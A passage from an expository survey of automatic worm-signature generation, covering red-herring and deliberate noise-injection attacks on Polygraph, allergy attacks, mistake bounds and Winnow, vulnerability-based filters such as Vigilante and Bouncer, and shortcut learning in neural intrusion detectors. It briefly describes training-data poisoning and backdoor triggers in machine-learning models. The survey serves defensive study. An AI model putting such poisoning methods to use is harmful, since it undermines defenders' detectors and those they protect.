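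No threshold can then separate the two. A threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocks a whole class of harmless messages, and a higher one misses every copy of the worm. More samples don't help, because the scores remain in the wrong order. Newsome and colleagues expected most sites to prefer missing the worm. They thought Bayesian spam filters had a similar weakness, because a filter trained on misleading spam might start to block legitimate mail with the same vocabulary.

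### Mislabelled noise in the suspicious pool

The suspicious pool may also contain flows that are not attacks. Polygraph tolerated up to 80% noise when the noise was ordinary harmless traffic. In 2006, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues showed in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* that this figure does not apply to noise that a worm produces on purpose.

Honeypots and scan detectors like Autograph's label a flow by its source or destination rather than by what it did. A worm can therefore send harmless decoys that get the same label as the worm itself. This violates the assumption that labelling errors are accidental and unrelated to the worm.

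Accidental noise shares little with a worm apart from common protocol words, so Polygraph's clustering can usually separate the two. But a decoy can share rarer content with one copy of the worm than two copies share with each other. Polygraph chooses the mergers that cause the fewest false positives and never undoes one, so it may pair a worm flow with a decoy. The resulting signature then contains only tokens that the pair shares, which do not include the content the exploit needs.

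Decoys also distort the Bayes signature by raising the scores of tokens that are fairly common in harmless traffic. In one test, the signature wrongly flagged about 11,800 of 100,459 harmless web requests (11.74%) at the highest threshold that still caught every copy of the worm. It missed every copy at the next threshold tried. Without decoys, a signature that matched the worm's invariant content would have flagged seven of those requests.

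Perdisci and colleagues repeated the experiment with two sets of decoys, 45 times with the first and 20 times with the second. Polygraph's software was not public, so they wrote their own version from the published description. They counted a conjunction or ordered signature as a failure if it did not match the worm. They counted a Bayes signature as a failure if it caught the worm but also flagged more than 1% of the innocuous pool.

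| Signatures that failed | First set, 50% noise | First set, 67% noise | Second set, 50% noise | Second set, 67% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3% of runs | 88.9% | 65% | 95% |
| Ordered tokens | 60.0% | 73.3% | 40% | 90% |
| Bayes | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All three at once | 44.4% | 62.2% | 20% | 85% |

Perdisci and colleagues wrote that 50% noise could prevent useful signatures most of the time. This is true of most of the signature types taken separately, but in more than half of the runs at that noise level, at least one of the three types still worked. A defender could have benefited from this only by knowing which one worked, and using all three together would have meant accepting the Bayes signature's false positives.

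They also considered Nemean, a generator that interprets network protocols instead of treating traffic as plain bytes. They argued, without running an experiment, that decoys could mislead it too, because it collects its samples in the same way and groups connections that look alike.

A monitor on the server can keep harmless decoys out of the training pool by detecting whether a flow actually exploits the software. Newsome and colleagues recommended such monitoring against mislabelled noise, but their results show that it is not sufficient, because red herrings arrive inside real attacks and so remain even in a perfectly labelled pool.

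### Signatures that block harmless traffic

If a generator sends its signatures straight to a filter, a bad signature can block legitimate users. Chung and Mok (2006) named this problem in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*. In an allergy attack, someone manipulates the generator into producing signatures that match normal traffic, so that the filter causes a denial of service on the network it is supposed to protect. The signatures contain material from harmless messages and may contain nothing that any exploit requires. The attack works because the generator wrongly treats content repeated in suspicious traffic as part of an attack.

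Chung and Mok considered this potentially more serious than the failure to catch polymorphic worms. That seems right for systems that block traffic automatically, because an allergic signature does harm even when there is no worm, while a signature that misses a worm leaves the network no worse off than it would be without the signature.

A signature generator can test each new signature on a corpus, a stored collection of normal traffic, and reject it if it matches too much. In *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, Chung and Mok (2007) argued that this test does not solve the problem when normal traffic has certain characteristics that are common in practice, and they described two forms of the attack that the test cannot stop.

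A corpus has at least two general limits. First, it shows what was normal when it was recorded, and Newsome and colleagues acknowledged that an old recording may lack content that is common now. Second, a false-positive rate is an average over all traffic, so a signature that matches only 0.5% of flows may still block every request to one small service. Chung and Mok proposed measuring the damage with a metric based on PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links to them. Such a metric can give more weight to the loss of an important page than an obscure one, even if the filter blocks the same number of requests.

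### Counting mistakes when an adversary chooses the examples

The red-herring and noise attacks exploited the details of particular systems, so a better learner might have escaped them. To find out whether any learner could, researchers needed a measure of learning that does not depend on typical samples. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) had already described one, now known as the mistake-bound model. In each round, the learner sees an example, predicts its label and then finds out whether the prediction was right. A mistake bound is the largest number of wrong predictions the learner can make over any sequence of examples.

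A mistake bound holds even if an adversary chooses both the examples and their order. It does not limit when the mistakes happen, so an adversary can repeat one easy example for a long time and introduce the difficult ones later.

*Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) adapts results from learning theory to signature generation. It proves lower bounds on the number of mistakes that any pattern-extraction algorithm must make under common assumptions. Pattern-extraction algorithms, such as Polygraph and Hamsa, build signatures from byte strings found in the samples.

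A small example shows how a bound of this kind arises. Suppose an exploit needs one token and the learner has eight candidates. All eight have appeared in every sample so far and none occurs in ordinary harmless traffic, so nothing in the data distinguishes them. The next message contains four of the eight. If the learner classifies it as an attack, the needed token may be one of the missing four, making this a false alarm. If the learner classifies it as harmless, the needed token may be one of the four present, making this a missed attack. Either answer can be wrong and still leave four candidates. The same can happen with four candidates and then with two, for a total of three mistakes. In general, *r* candidates allow log₂ *r* mistakes if *r* is a power of two.

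This argument applies to a deterministic learner, one that always gives the same answer after the same history. An adversary who knows the program can predict each answer and arrange for it to be wrong. A randomized learner makes some choices by chance, which the adversary cannot predict. But if the needed token is equally likely to be in either half, any answer is still wrong half the time, so the learner makes at least (log₂ *r*)/2 mistakes on average.

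A learner that must never raise a false alarm can do much worse. It has to require all the remaining candidates, because any of them might be the one the exploit needs. It can therefore miss an attack each time one token disappears, up to *r* − 1 times.

| Tokens the learner cannot tell apart | Misses possible if it allows no false alarms | Mistakes forced on a deterministic learner | Average mistakes forced on a randomized learner |
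|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 63 | 6 | 3 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 10 | 5 |

Polygraph's conjunction learner behaves like the learner that allows no false alarms, which is why red herrings delayed it for so long. Axelsson's arithmetic on rare intrusions showed good reasons for designing a learner that way, but the table suggests how much this caution hurts the learner when an adversary supplies the samples.

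Randomness can make a larger difference under other assumptions. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) considers an adversary who corrupts a limited share of the training data. Hanneke and colleagues had earlier shown that even a little poisoning can drive a deterministic learner's error close to 100%. The paper proves that a suitable randomized learner's extra error shrinks along with the corrupted share, even if the adversary can see all of its random choices. This result is of little help in signature generation, however, because the worm's author may have written every attack sample in the pool.

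The bounds that Venkataraman and colleagues proved apply to any existing or future algorithm that makes similar assumptions. They also apply to signatures based on exploit properties other than byte strings, if an attacker can manipulate those properties.

They also identified conditions under which the bounds weaken and pattern extraction may work. In the example with eight tokens, the bound weakens if the learner can rule out candidates in some other way. For instance, a learner given the information that the date on a web server's reply has no effect on an image decoder could discard the timestamp without making a mistake.

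Learning can still succeed despite a lower bound on mistakes. In the example, doubling the number of red herrings adds only one forced mistake, provided that the learner may sometimes raise a false alarm. Most of the 330,000 infections in the simulation therefore seem to have come from how the conjunction learner worked rather than from a limit that every learner faces. The harm from a few unavoidable mistakes depends on the attack. Ten mistakes do little harm in spam filtering, but ten missed samples of a fast worm may lead to thousands of infected machines.

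### Winnow: a learner with a proved limit on its mistakes

Newsome and colleagues suggested further research on Winnow, an algorithm Littlestone published in 1988, but they did not test it on worms. Winnow is designed for problems in which only a few of many features matter, and it keeps a weight for each feature.

The basic version of Winnow learns rules of the form "A or B or C", whereas a conjunction signature has the form "A and B and C". A conjunction is easy to convert to the "or" form, because a message fails to match it exactly when A is missing, or B is missing, or C is missing. Winnow can therefore learn which missing tokens make a message harmless.

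Suppose that there are *n* candidate tokens. Each starts with a weight of 1, and the learner adds up the weights of the tokens that are missing from a message. If the total exceeds *n*/2, it calls the message harmless, and otherwise it calls it an attack. It changes the weights only after a mistake:

- If it missed an attack, it sets the weight of every token missing from that message to zero, because the attack worked without them.
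- If it raised a false alarm, it doubles the weight of every token missing from that message, because at least one of them must be necessary.

Ordinary harmless messages lack most of the candidate tokens, so even the initial signature doesn't match them. A copy of the worm that lacks only a few red herrings still matches. It escapes only if the tokens it lacks have a combined weight of more than *n*/2, and the learner then discards all of those tokens at once. Polygraph's conjunction learner also discards every token that a missed copy lacks, but a copy can escape it by lacking just one.

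Littlestone proved that with these settings, if *k* of the tokens are necessary, the number of mistakes is at most

2*k* log₂ *n* + 2

With three necessary tokens among 1,000 candidates, this comes to 61 mistakes. A learner that starts by requiring all 1,000 tokens may make 997. Littlestone also proved a lower bound for every deterministic learner, which is 24 mistakes here, so Winnow's guarantee is within a factor of three of the best possible.

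In the worm simulation, each missed sample let the worm infect about one in a thousand of the remaining vulnerable machines. At that rate, if all 61 mistakes were missed attacks, the worm would infect about 6% of the machines before the learner stopped making mistakes. With 997 misses, it would infect about 63%. Winnow would be a large improvement, though 6% is still about twelve times the share infected by the ordinary polymorphic worm.

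This result depends on multiplying the weights. The Perceptron, an older algorithm, also compares a weighted sum with a threshold, but it corrects its weights by adding and subtracting. Kivinen and Warmuth (1995), in *The Perceptron algorithm vs. Winnow*, described an adversary that can force the Perceptron to make (*n* − *k* + 1)/2 mistakes on the same kind of problem, or 499 in the example above. They also found that its mistakes grew almost in proportion to the number of features, even on simple random data.

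Winnow's guarantee depends on conditions that a network filter may not meet. The learner must be told the correct label after each prediction, but a filter does not normally learn that a message it let through was an attack, or that one it blocked was harmless. The guarantee also assumes that some fixed set of tokens separates attacks from harmless messages. It doesn't cover flaws like the one Van Gundy and colleagues found, where the attack leaves something out. Some of the 61 mistakes may also be false alarms, which a site that blocks traffic automatically may be unwilling to risk.

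*ERASER*, a later thesis on worm signatures, presents a related learning method that forces each successful evasion to reveal significant information about the worm's true invariants. The thesis proves that the method resists evasion even by several cooperating worms. In tests on traffic from a large internet provider, it remained highly accurate under a broad range of attacks. The method looks for strings that stay the same across worm instances and rarely appear in normal traffic, so it too needs an exploit with distinctive content.

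### Defences and what they cost

Perdisci and colleagues considered filtering decoys out of the suspicious pool with a list of known misleading strings. They doubted this would work because the list would have to be very large, searching for everything on it would be slow, and filtering might remove strings that a good signature needs. For the Bayes signature, they suggested counting each byte of a message toward only one token, so that overlapping tokens could not add to the score several times. They expected this to reduce the false positives but not to rule out the attack.

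The Polygraph team protected the innocuous pool by using a recording made before the flaw was discovered, so that nobody could have placed the worm's content in it. Newsome and colleagues later recognized that this defence was incomplete, because misleading tokens need not be related to the flaw, and a patient attacker could have introduced them before the recording began. An older recording is also less representative of current traffic, which makes false positives more likely.

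Both teams recommended methods that observe what an attack does. Perdisci and colleagues wanted a system to compare observations from several sensors, on servers as well as on the network, before it accepted a sample. They left the design to future work. They thought monitoring the server alone was too narrow, because the methods available at the time dealt mainly with worms that attack applications. They considered those methods ineffective against worms such as Sasser, which attack the operating system.

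Newsome and colleagues trust analysis of the vulnerable program more, because observing the program as an attack takes it over can identify the features of the input that affect the exploit. A red herring has no such effect, so the analysis is much less likely to include it in a signature. However, every monitoring point must run the vulnerable software, and the monitoring slows it down considerably. A pattern-extraction system needs only a copy of the traffic, which it can collect at the edge of a network without knowing what software the machines inside run.

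They also suggested training on attack samples from a source other than the attacker. ShieldGen, a system by Cui and colleagues that Van Gundy and colleagues describe, does something close to this. It starts with a captured exploit, makes new versions that relax different conditions in turn, and uses a detector on a host to check whether each version still succeeds. The necessary conditions become the signature. This is the removal test that defines invariant content, and a red herring fails it because the exploit still works without it. ShieldGen needs a description of the network protocol and a host that can recognize a successful exploit. It is less precise than a full analysis of the program but can be used more widely.

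## Signatures derived from the software flaw: Vigilante and vulnerability-based signatures

Anyone who has the vulnerable program can use it to find out which inputs trigger the flaw. Samples then matter much less, because one is enough to locate the flaw.

### Filters that people wrote by hand

*Shield* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2004) describes filters, called shields, that each protect against one known flaw. The vendor of the flawed software would normally write the shield and send it to users, who could install it before they trusted the official patch. Administrators had some reason to wait, since Microsoft had to revise the patches for ten of the 49 security bulletins it published in 2003, in eight cases because of side effects. A shield acts only on network messages, so its author can test it by replaying recorded traffic and checking that it blocks nothing.

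The shield for the Slammer worm checks only whether a message to a certain port is too long for the buffer, the fixed area of memory into which the database server copies it. The shield contains no bytes from the worm. Other flaws can be exploited only at a certain stage of an exchange between two machines. For these, the person writing the shield lists the messages that lead to that stage, and the shield follows each exchange and tests only the message that could exploit the flaw.

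Wang and colleagues used the 49 bulletins to estimate how widely the method would work. Twelve described flaws that a worm could have used, all of them buffer overflows in servers that were easy to shield. Another 24 described flaws that needed some action by a user, such as visiting a malicious website. These were usually hard to shield, because a filter might have to run a page's script to determine what it did. In a small test for false positives, the Slammer shield wrongly blocked none of the 36 cases in the vendor's test suite. A person with a fairly deep understanding of the protocol also had to write each shield.

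### A string and a length limit compared

Suppose a program reserves a 16-byte buffer for a user name and copies in whatever name a message contains, without checking its length. Any name longer than 16 bytes overwrites the memory next to the buffer. In the only captured attack, the name is "BLUE" repeated ten times.

| Rule | The sample: "BLUE" ten times | Attack with "GREEN" ten times | Attack with "BLUE" five times | Harmless name "BLUEBELL" |
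|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "BLUE" | matches | misses | matches | flags by mistake |
| Contains "BLUE" ten times in a row | matches | misses | misses | ignores |
| Name longer than 16 bytes | matches | matches | matches | ignores |

The length limit covers every variant because the excess length causes the overflow. Polygraph's conjunction learner could not learn this limit from any number of samples, because a list of required strings cannot express "longer than 16 bytes".

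### Following input through the program

To find such a condition automatically, an analyst first has to know which bytes of a message do the harm. Newsome and Song (2005), in *Dynamic Taint Analysis for Automatic Detection, Analysis, and Signature Generation of Exploits*, built a tool for this called TaintCheck. It runs the program in an emulator, without needing the source code, and works in three steps:

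1. It marks every byte that arrives from the network as tainted, and keeps a record of the mark alongside the program's memory.
2. It follows the marks. When an instruction copies data or calculates with it, the result becomes tainted if any of the data was. Constants in the program's own code stay clean.
3. It raises an alarm if the program is about to use tainted data in a forbidden way, chiefly as the address of the next instruction to run.

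In the user-name example, copying a long enough name into the buffer carries the taint past the buffer's end and into the return address, the stored location where the program resumes when the current routine ends. That address normally comes from the program itself, so a tainted one means that outside data has replaced it. TaintCheck raises the alarm when the program tries to use the address, and can trace the address back to the message bytes that supplied it.

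TaintCheck detected every attack that Newsome and Song tried, including exploits for three real servers. It raised no false alarms on 158,855 queries to a university's name server. However, programs took 1.5 to 40 times as long to run under it. Compressing a 15-megabyte package took 305 seconds instead of 8.2, and serving a small web page took about 25 milliseconds instead of one.

The method misses some effects of tainted input because it tracks copying and arithmetic but not decisions. If a program uses a tainted value to choose one of its own constants, the constant is not marked as tainted. Newsome and Song left decisions out because normal input influences them all the time, and they knew of no reliable way to distinguish that influence from an attack.

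They also took a first step toward signatures by using part of the value that an exploit writes over an address. The same kind of byte string identified Apache-Knacker in the Polygraph tests. It can come from a single sample, but it describes only one way of exploiting the flaw and would miss an exploit that wrote a different value. Taint analysis finds the bytes that matter, but a signature built from them generalizes only if it specifies what the program requires of those bytes.

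### Alerts that the recipient can check

*Vigilante* (Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2005) uses taint analysis as one of its detectors and spreads the work of detection over many machines. A computer that has no use for a database server can run one as a honeypot, under full analysis, without slowing any real work. Vigilante also numbers the incoming bytes so that it can trace a tainted value to its original message and its position in that message.

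When a detector catches an attack, it broadcasts a self-certifying alert. The alert names the vulnerable software and the kind of control an attacker can gain, and it includes the attack messages and the position of the bytes that give this control. A recipient can check the alert without trusting the sender. It starts a copy of the software in an isolated virtual machine, changes the bytes at the stated position in the messages so that they point to a harmless test function, and replays the messages. If the test function runs, outside data can control the software. A false alert fails this check, so an attacker can't use one to make other machines install a bad filter, as was possible with allergy attacks on earlier generators.

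Each recipient then generates its own filter. Costa and colleagues timed the three stages, in milliseconds, on real worms:

| Worm | Detecting the attack and creating the alert | Checking the alert | Generating the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 18 | 10 | 24 |
| Blaster | 206 | 18 | 273 |
| CodeRed | 2,667 | 75 | 3,402 |

In simulations with the speeds of these worms, one detector per thousand vulnerable machines was enough to keep infections below 5% of those machines. A detector needs only one sample to produce an alert, so a worm's author can't delay the first alert by making the copies differ. The simulations measured how fast alerts spread but did not test whether the resulting filters would stop every variant.

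### From one execution to a filter

To generate a filter, Vigilante replays the attack and records each decision the program makes that depends on the message. In the paper's example, a program adds 16 to the first byte of a message and continues only if the result is 49. It then copies bytes into a buffer until it meets a zero. The filter collects these conditions:

first byte + 16 = 49

second byte ≠ 0, third byte ≠ 0, and so on for each further byte copied

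A message that meets all the conditions can make the program follow the same path to the same overflow. The filter therefore has no false positives, provided the program can be in the same state as when it processed the sample. No test on recorded traffic could establish this guarantee, and none of the string-based generators offered a similar one.

The filter can still be too narrow, because some of the recorded conditions come from the sample and have nothing to do with the flaw. The Slammer filter took its length requirement from the sample and required a longer run of non-zero bytes than the overflow needs, so it would have missed variants with shorter messages.

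Costa and colleagues dealt with this by pairing the specific filter with a more general one. The general filter leaves out conditions that probably don't matter, such as conditions on bytes that come after those that give the attacker control. Messages that don't match the general filter go straight to the program, and Vigilante drops those that match both. A message that matches only the general filter goes to a copy of the program running under taint analysis, which checks whether it is an attack. A mistake in the general filter can therefore delay a legitimate message but doesn't block it.

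The general filter for Slammer caught every variation that could overwrite the return address. The filters for Blaster and CodeRed caught all changes to the worm's own code, but they still required certain characters to be in the same positions as in the sample, so an attack with those characters elsewhere in the message might have escaped.

### The exact set of inputs that trigger a flaw

Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, defined what all such filters are trying to approximate. They start with a program *P* and a vulnerability condition *c*, which describes a type of unsafe behaviour, such as writing outside a buffer. An expert states *c* once for each type of bug. The target is the set of all inputs *x* that make the program behave in this way:

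*L* = { *x* : running *P* on *x* satisfies *c* }

A perfect vulnerability signature matches every input in *L* and no others, without running *P*. The definition does not depend on what the attacker achieves, so *L* includes inputs that only crash the program. It also determines whether a signature should match any possible input, whereas researchers can measure the error rate of a signature learned from samples only on the test cases they have.

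The paper uses a small function that reads ten bytes to illustrate three ways of writing a signature. The input must begin with "g" or "G". The function skips any spaces and copies the next word into a four-byte buffer, so a word of five or more characters overflows it.

A Turing machine signature is a program made up of the parts of the original program that lead to the flaw, plus a check for unsafe behaviour. It can be exact, but it may contain loops, and no general method can determine in advance whether it will finish.

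A symbolic constraint signature is a list of logical conditions with no loops, so checking it always finishes. In the example, the first byte must be "g" or "G", followed by up to four spaces and then five characters other than spaces. Somebody must usually set a limit on how many repetitions of each program loop the signature covers, and the signature can miss attacks that exceed that limit.

Many detection tools already accept regular expressions, which are text patterns. The one here requires "g" or "G", any number of spaces, and at least five non-space characters. Regular expressions are fast to match but can't verify a checksum or easily express that one field must be smaller than another.

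| Form | Accuracy | Time to check an input | Time to create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine | can be exact | may never finish | polynomial in the program's length |
| Symbolic constraints | approximates loops and memory | polynomial in the signature's length | polynomial |
| Regular expression | least accurate | linear | exponential if it keeps all the detail of the constraints, polynomial if it approximates |

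Brumley and colleagues show that, in general, only the Turing machine form can avoid both false positives and false negatives. For the other two forms, they chose to avoid false positives and accept some missed attacks, the same preference that guided Polygraph's design.

### What a single path leaves in the signature

Their prototype begins with one exploit and the path it took through the program. They tested it on two real flaws.

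One flaw was in ATPhttpd, a small web server that overflows a buffer when the requested file name is longer than 677 characters. The prototype produced a regular expression for it in just over a second. The expression accepts "get" in any mix of upper and lower case and lets most other bytes vary, so it is far more general than anything Polygraph could have learned from one sample.

Brumley and colleagues seem too generous in calling this signature almost perfect. It doesn't cover "head" requests, which can also reach the flaw. It requires slashes at fixed positions in the file name because the sample had slashes there and the program tested for them. Its parts add up to a name of at least 816 characters, so it would miss shorter names that also cause the overflow. The slashes and extra length are incidental, but program analysis included them because they affected the sample's path through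 the program.

The other flaw was the one the Lion worm exploited in the BIND name server. The signature raised no false alarms on 1,000,000 requests, but Polygraph's conjunction signature had done equally well, so this result doesn't show which method is better. This signature also fixed some bytes at their positions in the sample, although, according to the paper, the position of the critical field depends on other parts of the request. The team checked the signature for each flaw against that flaw's known conditions and did not report tests on held-out exploits.

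They proposed widening a signature by adding more paths to the same flaw, and worked out how to find candidate paths. In ATPhttpd, 88% of all functions, including those in libraries, could lie on a path between the arrival of a request and the flaw. In both real programs, the paths went through library functions too large for the version of the prototype that handles many paths together, so the team tested that version only on synthetic examples. For one of these, the ten-byte function, it found the correct pattern in about 1.5 seconds.

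### How Bouncer widened its filters

*Bouncer* (Costa, Castro and colleagues, 2007) starts with a filter like Vigilante's specific one and then loosens it. In the paper's example, a program copies text from a message into a buffer if the message's third byte is 1. It also reads the first two bytes, but their values don't affect the overflow. The sample attack is three bytes equal to 1, then 1,500 non-zero bytes and a zero.

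| Stage | Conditions in the filter |
|---|---|
| Path of the sample | first and second bytes above 0; third byte 1; next 1,500 bytes non-zero; then a zero |
| After summarizing the library function that copies the text | first and second bytes above 0; third byte 1; next 1,013 bytes non-zero |
| After removing irrelevant decisions | third byte 1; next 1,013 bytes non-zero |

The summary replaces the conditions recorded inside a standard library function with a short statement of when that function overflows. An expert writes a template for each function once, and Bouncer fills in the sizes. To remove irrelevant conditions, Bouncer works backward from the overflow and keeps only the instructions that could affect whether the program reaches it. It uses both the recorded run and an analysis of the program's code, because the run doesn't show what would have happened if the program had taken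 a different branch. Without the code analysis, Bouncer could remove a necessary condition and cause false positives.

The last line of the table is the exact condition for this flaw. For more complicated flaws, Bouncer also makes new versions of the attack by deleting or repeating bytes. It runs each version against a monitored copy of the program to check whether it still triggers the flaw, which applies the removal test to the sample itself. Each version that does yields another filter, and the final filter blocks any message that matches at least one of these filters.

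The team worked out by hand which messages could exploit flaws in four real programs, then compared the filters with the results. None of the filters had false positives. The filters for Microsoft's SQL Server and for stunnel, a program that encrypts connections, missed no attacks, but those for two web servers missed some because web requests allow many equivalent spellings. One filter, for example, did not allow for spaces before the first word of the request.

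Slammer exploited the SQL Server flaw, and Vigilante and Bouncer seem to have defined an attack on that flaw differently. Vigilante's general filter covered messages long enough to overwrite the return address, while Bouncer's covered every message that overflowed the buffer, starting at 61 bytes. Both teams could report no missed attacks, because the shorter overflows that Vigilante's filter didn't cover count as attacks only under Bouncer's definition.

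Generating the filters took 4.7 hours for SQL Server and 16.2 hours for stunnel, and the runs for the two web servers reached the 24-hour limit without finishing. A first filter was ready within tens of seconds, so defenders could have used it while the analysis continued. Costa and colleagues estimated that 1,000 machines in parallel could have generated either the SQL Server or the stunnel filter in under a minute.

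Later projects worked on the same weakness. In *Creating Vulnerability Signatures Using Weakest Preconditions*, Brumley, Wang and colleagues sought signatures that covered more variants without adding false alarms. Caballero, Liang and colleagues found that small changes to an exploit message could often defeat existing signatures, so they built Elcano, which explores many paths to a flaw.

### Matching the structure of the worm's code

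In *Polymorphic Worm Detection Using Structural Information of Executables*, Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues (2005) also looked beyond byte strings, but they analysed the worm's code rather than the program it attacks. Their system divides any machine code in network traffic into blocks of instructions that run without a jump, maps which blocks can follow which, and fingerprints each connected group of ten blocks. Renaming registers or reordering blocks changes the bytes but leaves this map intact. As in EarlyBird, the system treats a fingerprint as suspicious when it recurs in traffic between many different machines.

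In one test, a public tool disguised a single worm in 100 ways. Two fingerprints covered 97 of the copies, one appearing in 66 and the other in 31. Among real malware families, all 300 pairs of Lovgate variants shared a fingerprint, but only 9 of 136 pairs of Korgo variants did. On nine days of harmless traffic, the system wrongly flagged 23 fingerprints even at a strict setting, nearly all of them from popular images and a presentation on the laboratory's web servers.

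A structural fingerprint generalizes over copies of one worm, while a vulnerability signature generalizes over attacks on one flaw. A new worm that exploits an old flaw would have a different structure, so the fingerprint could miss it. The fingerprint could still catch an old worm modified to exploit a new flaw, which no signature for the old flaw would match.

### Costs and attacks out of reach

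The analyzed program must often have the same version and settings as the copies that the signature is meant to protect. Vigilante and the prototype by Brumley and colleagues can work without source code, but Bouncer needs it for part of its analysis. All three also need a detector to recognize the attack before they can generate a signature. Once a signature exists, matching can be fast. *NetShield* (2010) reports checking at least 1.9 gigabits of traffic per second against 794 vulnerability signatures for web traffic on a single processor core.

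Encryption hinders any filter that sits between the network and the program. Wang and colleagues placed Shield on the user's machine, after the point where some forms of encryption end, but traffic that the application itself encrypts remained difficult to filter. They suggested that a shield with administrator rights could obtain the keys. In *Vulnerability Specific Execution Filtering for Exploit Prevention on Commodity Software*, Newsome, Brumley and Song instead proposed putting the check inside the running program, where the data is no longer encrypted.

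Many attacks exploit no software flaw. A fraudster may email an accounts department and ask it to pay an invoice into a new bank account. The mail program handles this message correctly, and the harm comes from a person's decision to pay. Malware that looks up its operator's domain name also uses the network in an ordinary way. In both cases, an analyst has no forbidden program behavior to trace back to particular bytes, so the rule writer must use other evidence to judge which features the attack needs.

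## Neural-network detectors that learned features of the dataset

Even if an attack exploits no software flaw, a defender can collect examples of it and train a model to separate them from harmless activity. Many researchers use a neural network, which turns each input into a score through layers of arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in those layers until the scores match the labels. Analysts don't have to pick out strings or write conditions, but they also can't read the conditions the network has learned. Several published detectors with nearly perfect results turned out to depend on accidents in how their training data was recorded.

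### Why an ordinary test misses a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues (2020) described a shortcut as an unintended solution that performs well on the training data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of later research, builds on this description and distinguishes shortcuts from spurious correlations, which earlier papers often conflated. A spurious correlation is a tendency in the data for a feature irrelevant to the task to occur with a particular label, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation.

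The survey's running example is a model that sorts photographs into land birds and water birds, but learns to use the background instead of the bird. The survey calls the correlation between bird and background world-induced, because water birds do spend more time on water. It calls a correlation sampling-induced when it comes only from the way somebody collected the data, for example if every photograph of a water bird carries the same photographer's signature. The survey also stresses that relevance depends on the task, since the background is the right feature to use for classifying habitats.

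Training rewards correct answers however the model reaches them, so it tends to favour a shortcut that is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant feature. A large network can also memorize the few examples in which the shortcut fails, which removes the training error that would otherwise push it to learn a better feature.

An attacker can create a shortcut deliberately. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a few training examples that contain a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, and gives them a label of their choice. The trained model then assigns that label to any input with the trigger. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats the trigger as a spurious correlation, which makes it similar to the red herrings in worm samples.

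Researchers usually evaluate a model by shuffling one dataset, training on most of it and testing on the rest. Any quirk in how the data was recorded therefore appears in both the training and test data. If a laboratory records all its attacks from a computer with one operating system and all its harmless traffic from a computer with another, a model that recognizes only the operating system gets a perfect score.

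The problem gets worse when one attack produces many connections, because a random split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) instead split public datasets by attack event. Performance dropped substantially, and the study concluded that many near-perfect results in the field are largely due to flawed evaluation.

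### How Trustee turns a model into a small tree

To find out what a trained model relies on, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a tool called Trustee. It approximates the model with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow from top to bottom. With the settings they recommend as a starting point, it works like this:

1. Trustee collects the model's own answers on its training data and uses them in place of the true labels.
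2. It draws a random 30% of the data, trains a tree on part of that sample and compares the tree with the model on the rest.
3. It adds the cases where the two disagree back into the data, so that later trees see them more often. It repeats the sampling and training 50 times.
4. It keeps the tree that agrees with the model most often and cuts it down to the ten branches that handle the most inputs.
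5. It runs the whole procedure ten times and chooses the tree that agrees best with the others.

The tree's fidelity is how closely it agrees with the model, including where the model is wrong, because the investigator wants the tree to copy the model's mistakes too. An expert must then read the tree and judge whether its tests make sense. Jacobs and colleagues point out that finding a single shortcut is enough to show that a model can't be trusted, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the model is sound.

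### A VPN detector that recognized the file format

One of their cases was a neural network that distinguished virtual private network (VPN) traffic from other traffic. A VPN encrypts a user's traffic and relays it through another server. The neural network read the first 784 bytes of each recorded session. Its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9% for both kinds of traffic.

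Trustee reduced the network to a tree with three tests, each on a single byte, and the tree reproduced every decision on the test data. The three bytes had nothing to do with VPNs. All the non-VPN recordings included an Ethernet header, which carries the hardware addresses of machines on a local network, and about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked one. The missing header shifted the bytes after it, so byte 49, which the tree tested first, held a protocol number (6 or 17) in most VPN samples and part of a hardware address in the other samples.

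Jacobs and colleagues then altered the test data and ran the same network on it. They reported the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Bytes altered in the test data | Average F1 | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.955 | 95.6% |
| The tree's three bytes | 0.955 | 95.6% |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 | 86.1% |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 | 75.7% |
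| 0 to 127 | 0.398 | 55.5% |

When the first 128 bytes were altered, the network did little better than chance. This is good evidence that it had learned almost nothing from the remaining 656 bytes. But those 128 bytes extend past the headers, so some of the drop in performance may come from legitimate information that the alteration also destroyed.

In the second row, changing the three bytes should have made the network misclassify every VPN sample, according to the tree, but the scores did not change. The researchers had not retrained the network, so it must already have been using other bytes that carried the same information. The tree's perfect fidelity had been measured on data with the same accidental patterns as the training data. Once the researchers broke one of those patterns, the tree no longer predicted the network's output. An explanation tested only on data that resembles the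 training data can fail for the same reason a detector can.

### A Heartbleed detector that missed 1,000 attacks out of 1,000

The second case involved a random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees, and it shows that shortcuts are not limited to neural networks. The training data came from CIC-IDS-2017, a widely used public dataset that a laboratory generated by staging 13 kinds of attack. The dataset describes each connection by 78 summary features, such as duration and packet size. Several research groups had reported average precision and recall above 99% on it.

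In one of the attacks, Heartbleed, an attacker sends a server a short "heartbeat" message that states a false, larger size, and a vulnerable server replies with that many bytes, including private data from its memory. The tree that Trustee produced isolated all the Heartbleed samples by testing only whether the server's largest reply exceeded about 12,000 bytes. When Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets separated the samples almost as well, because whoever staged the attack had never closed the connection between heartbeats.

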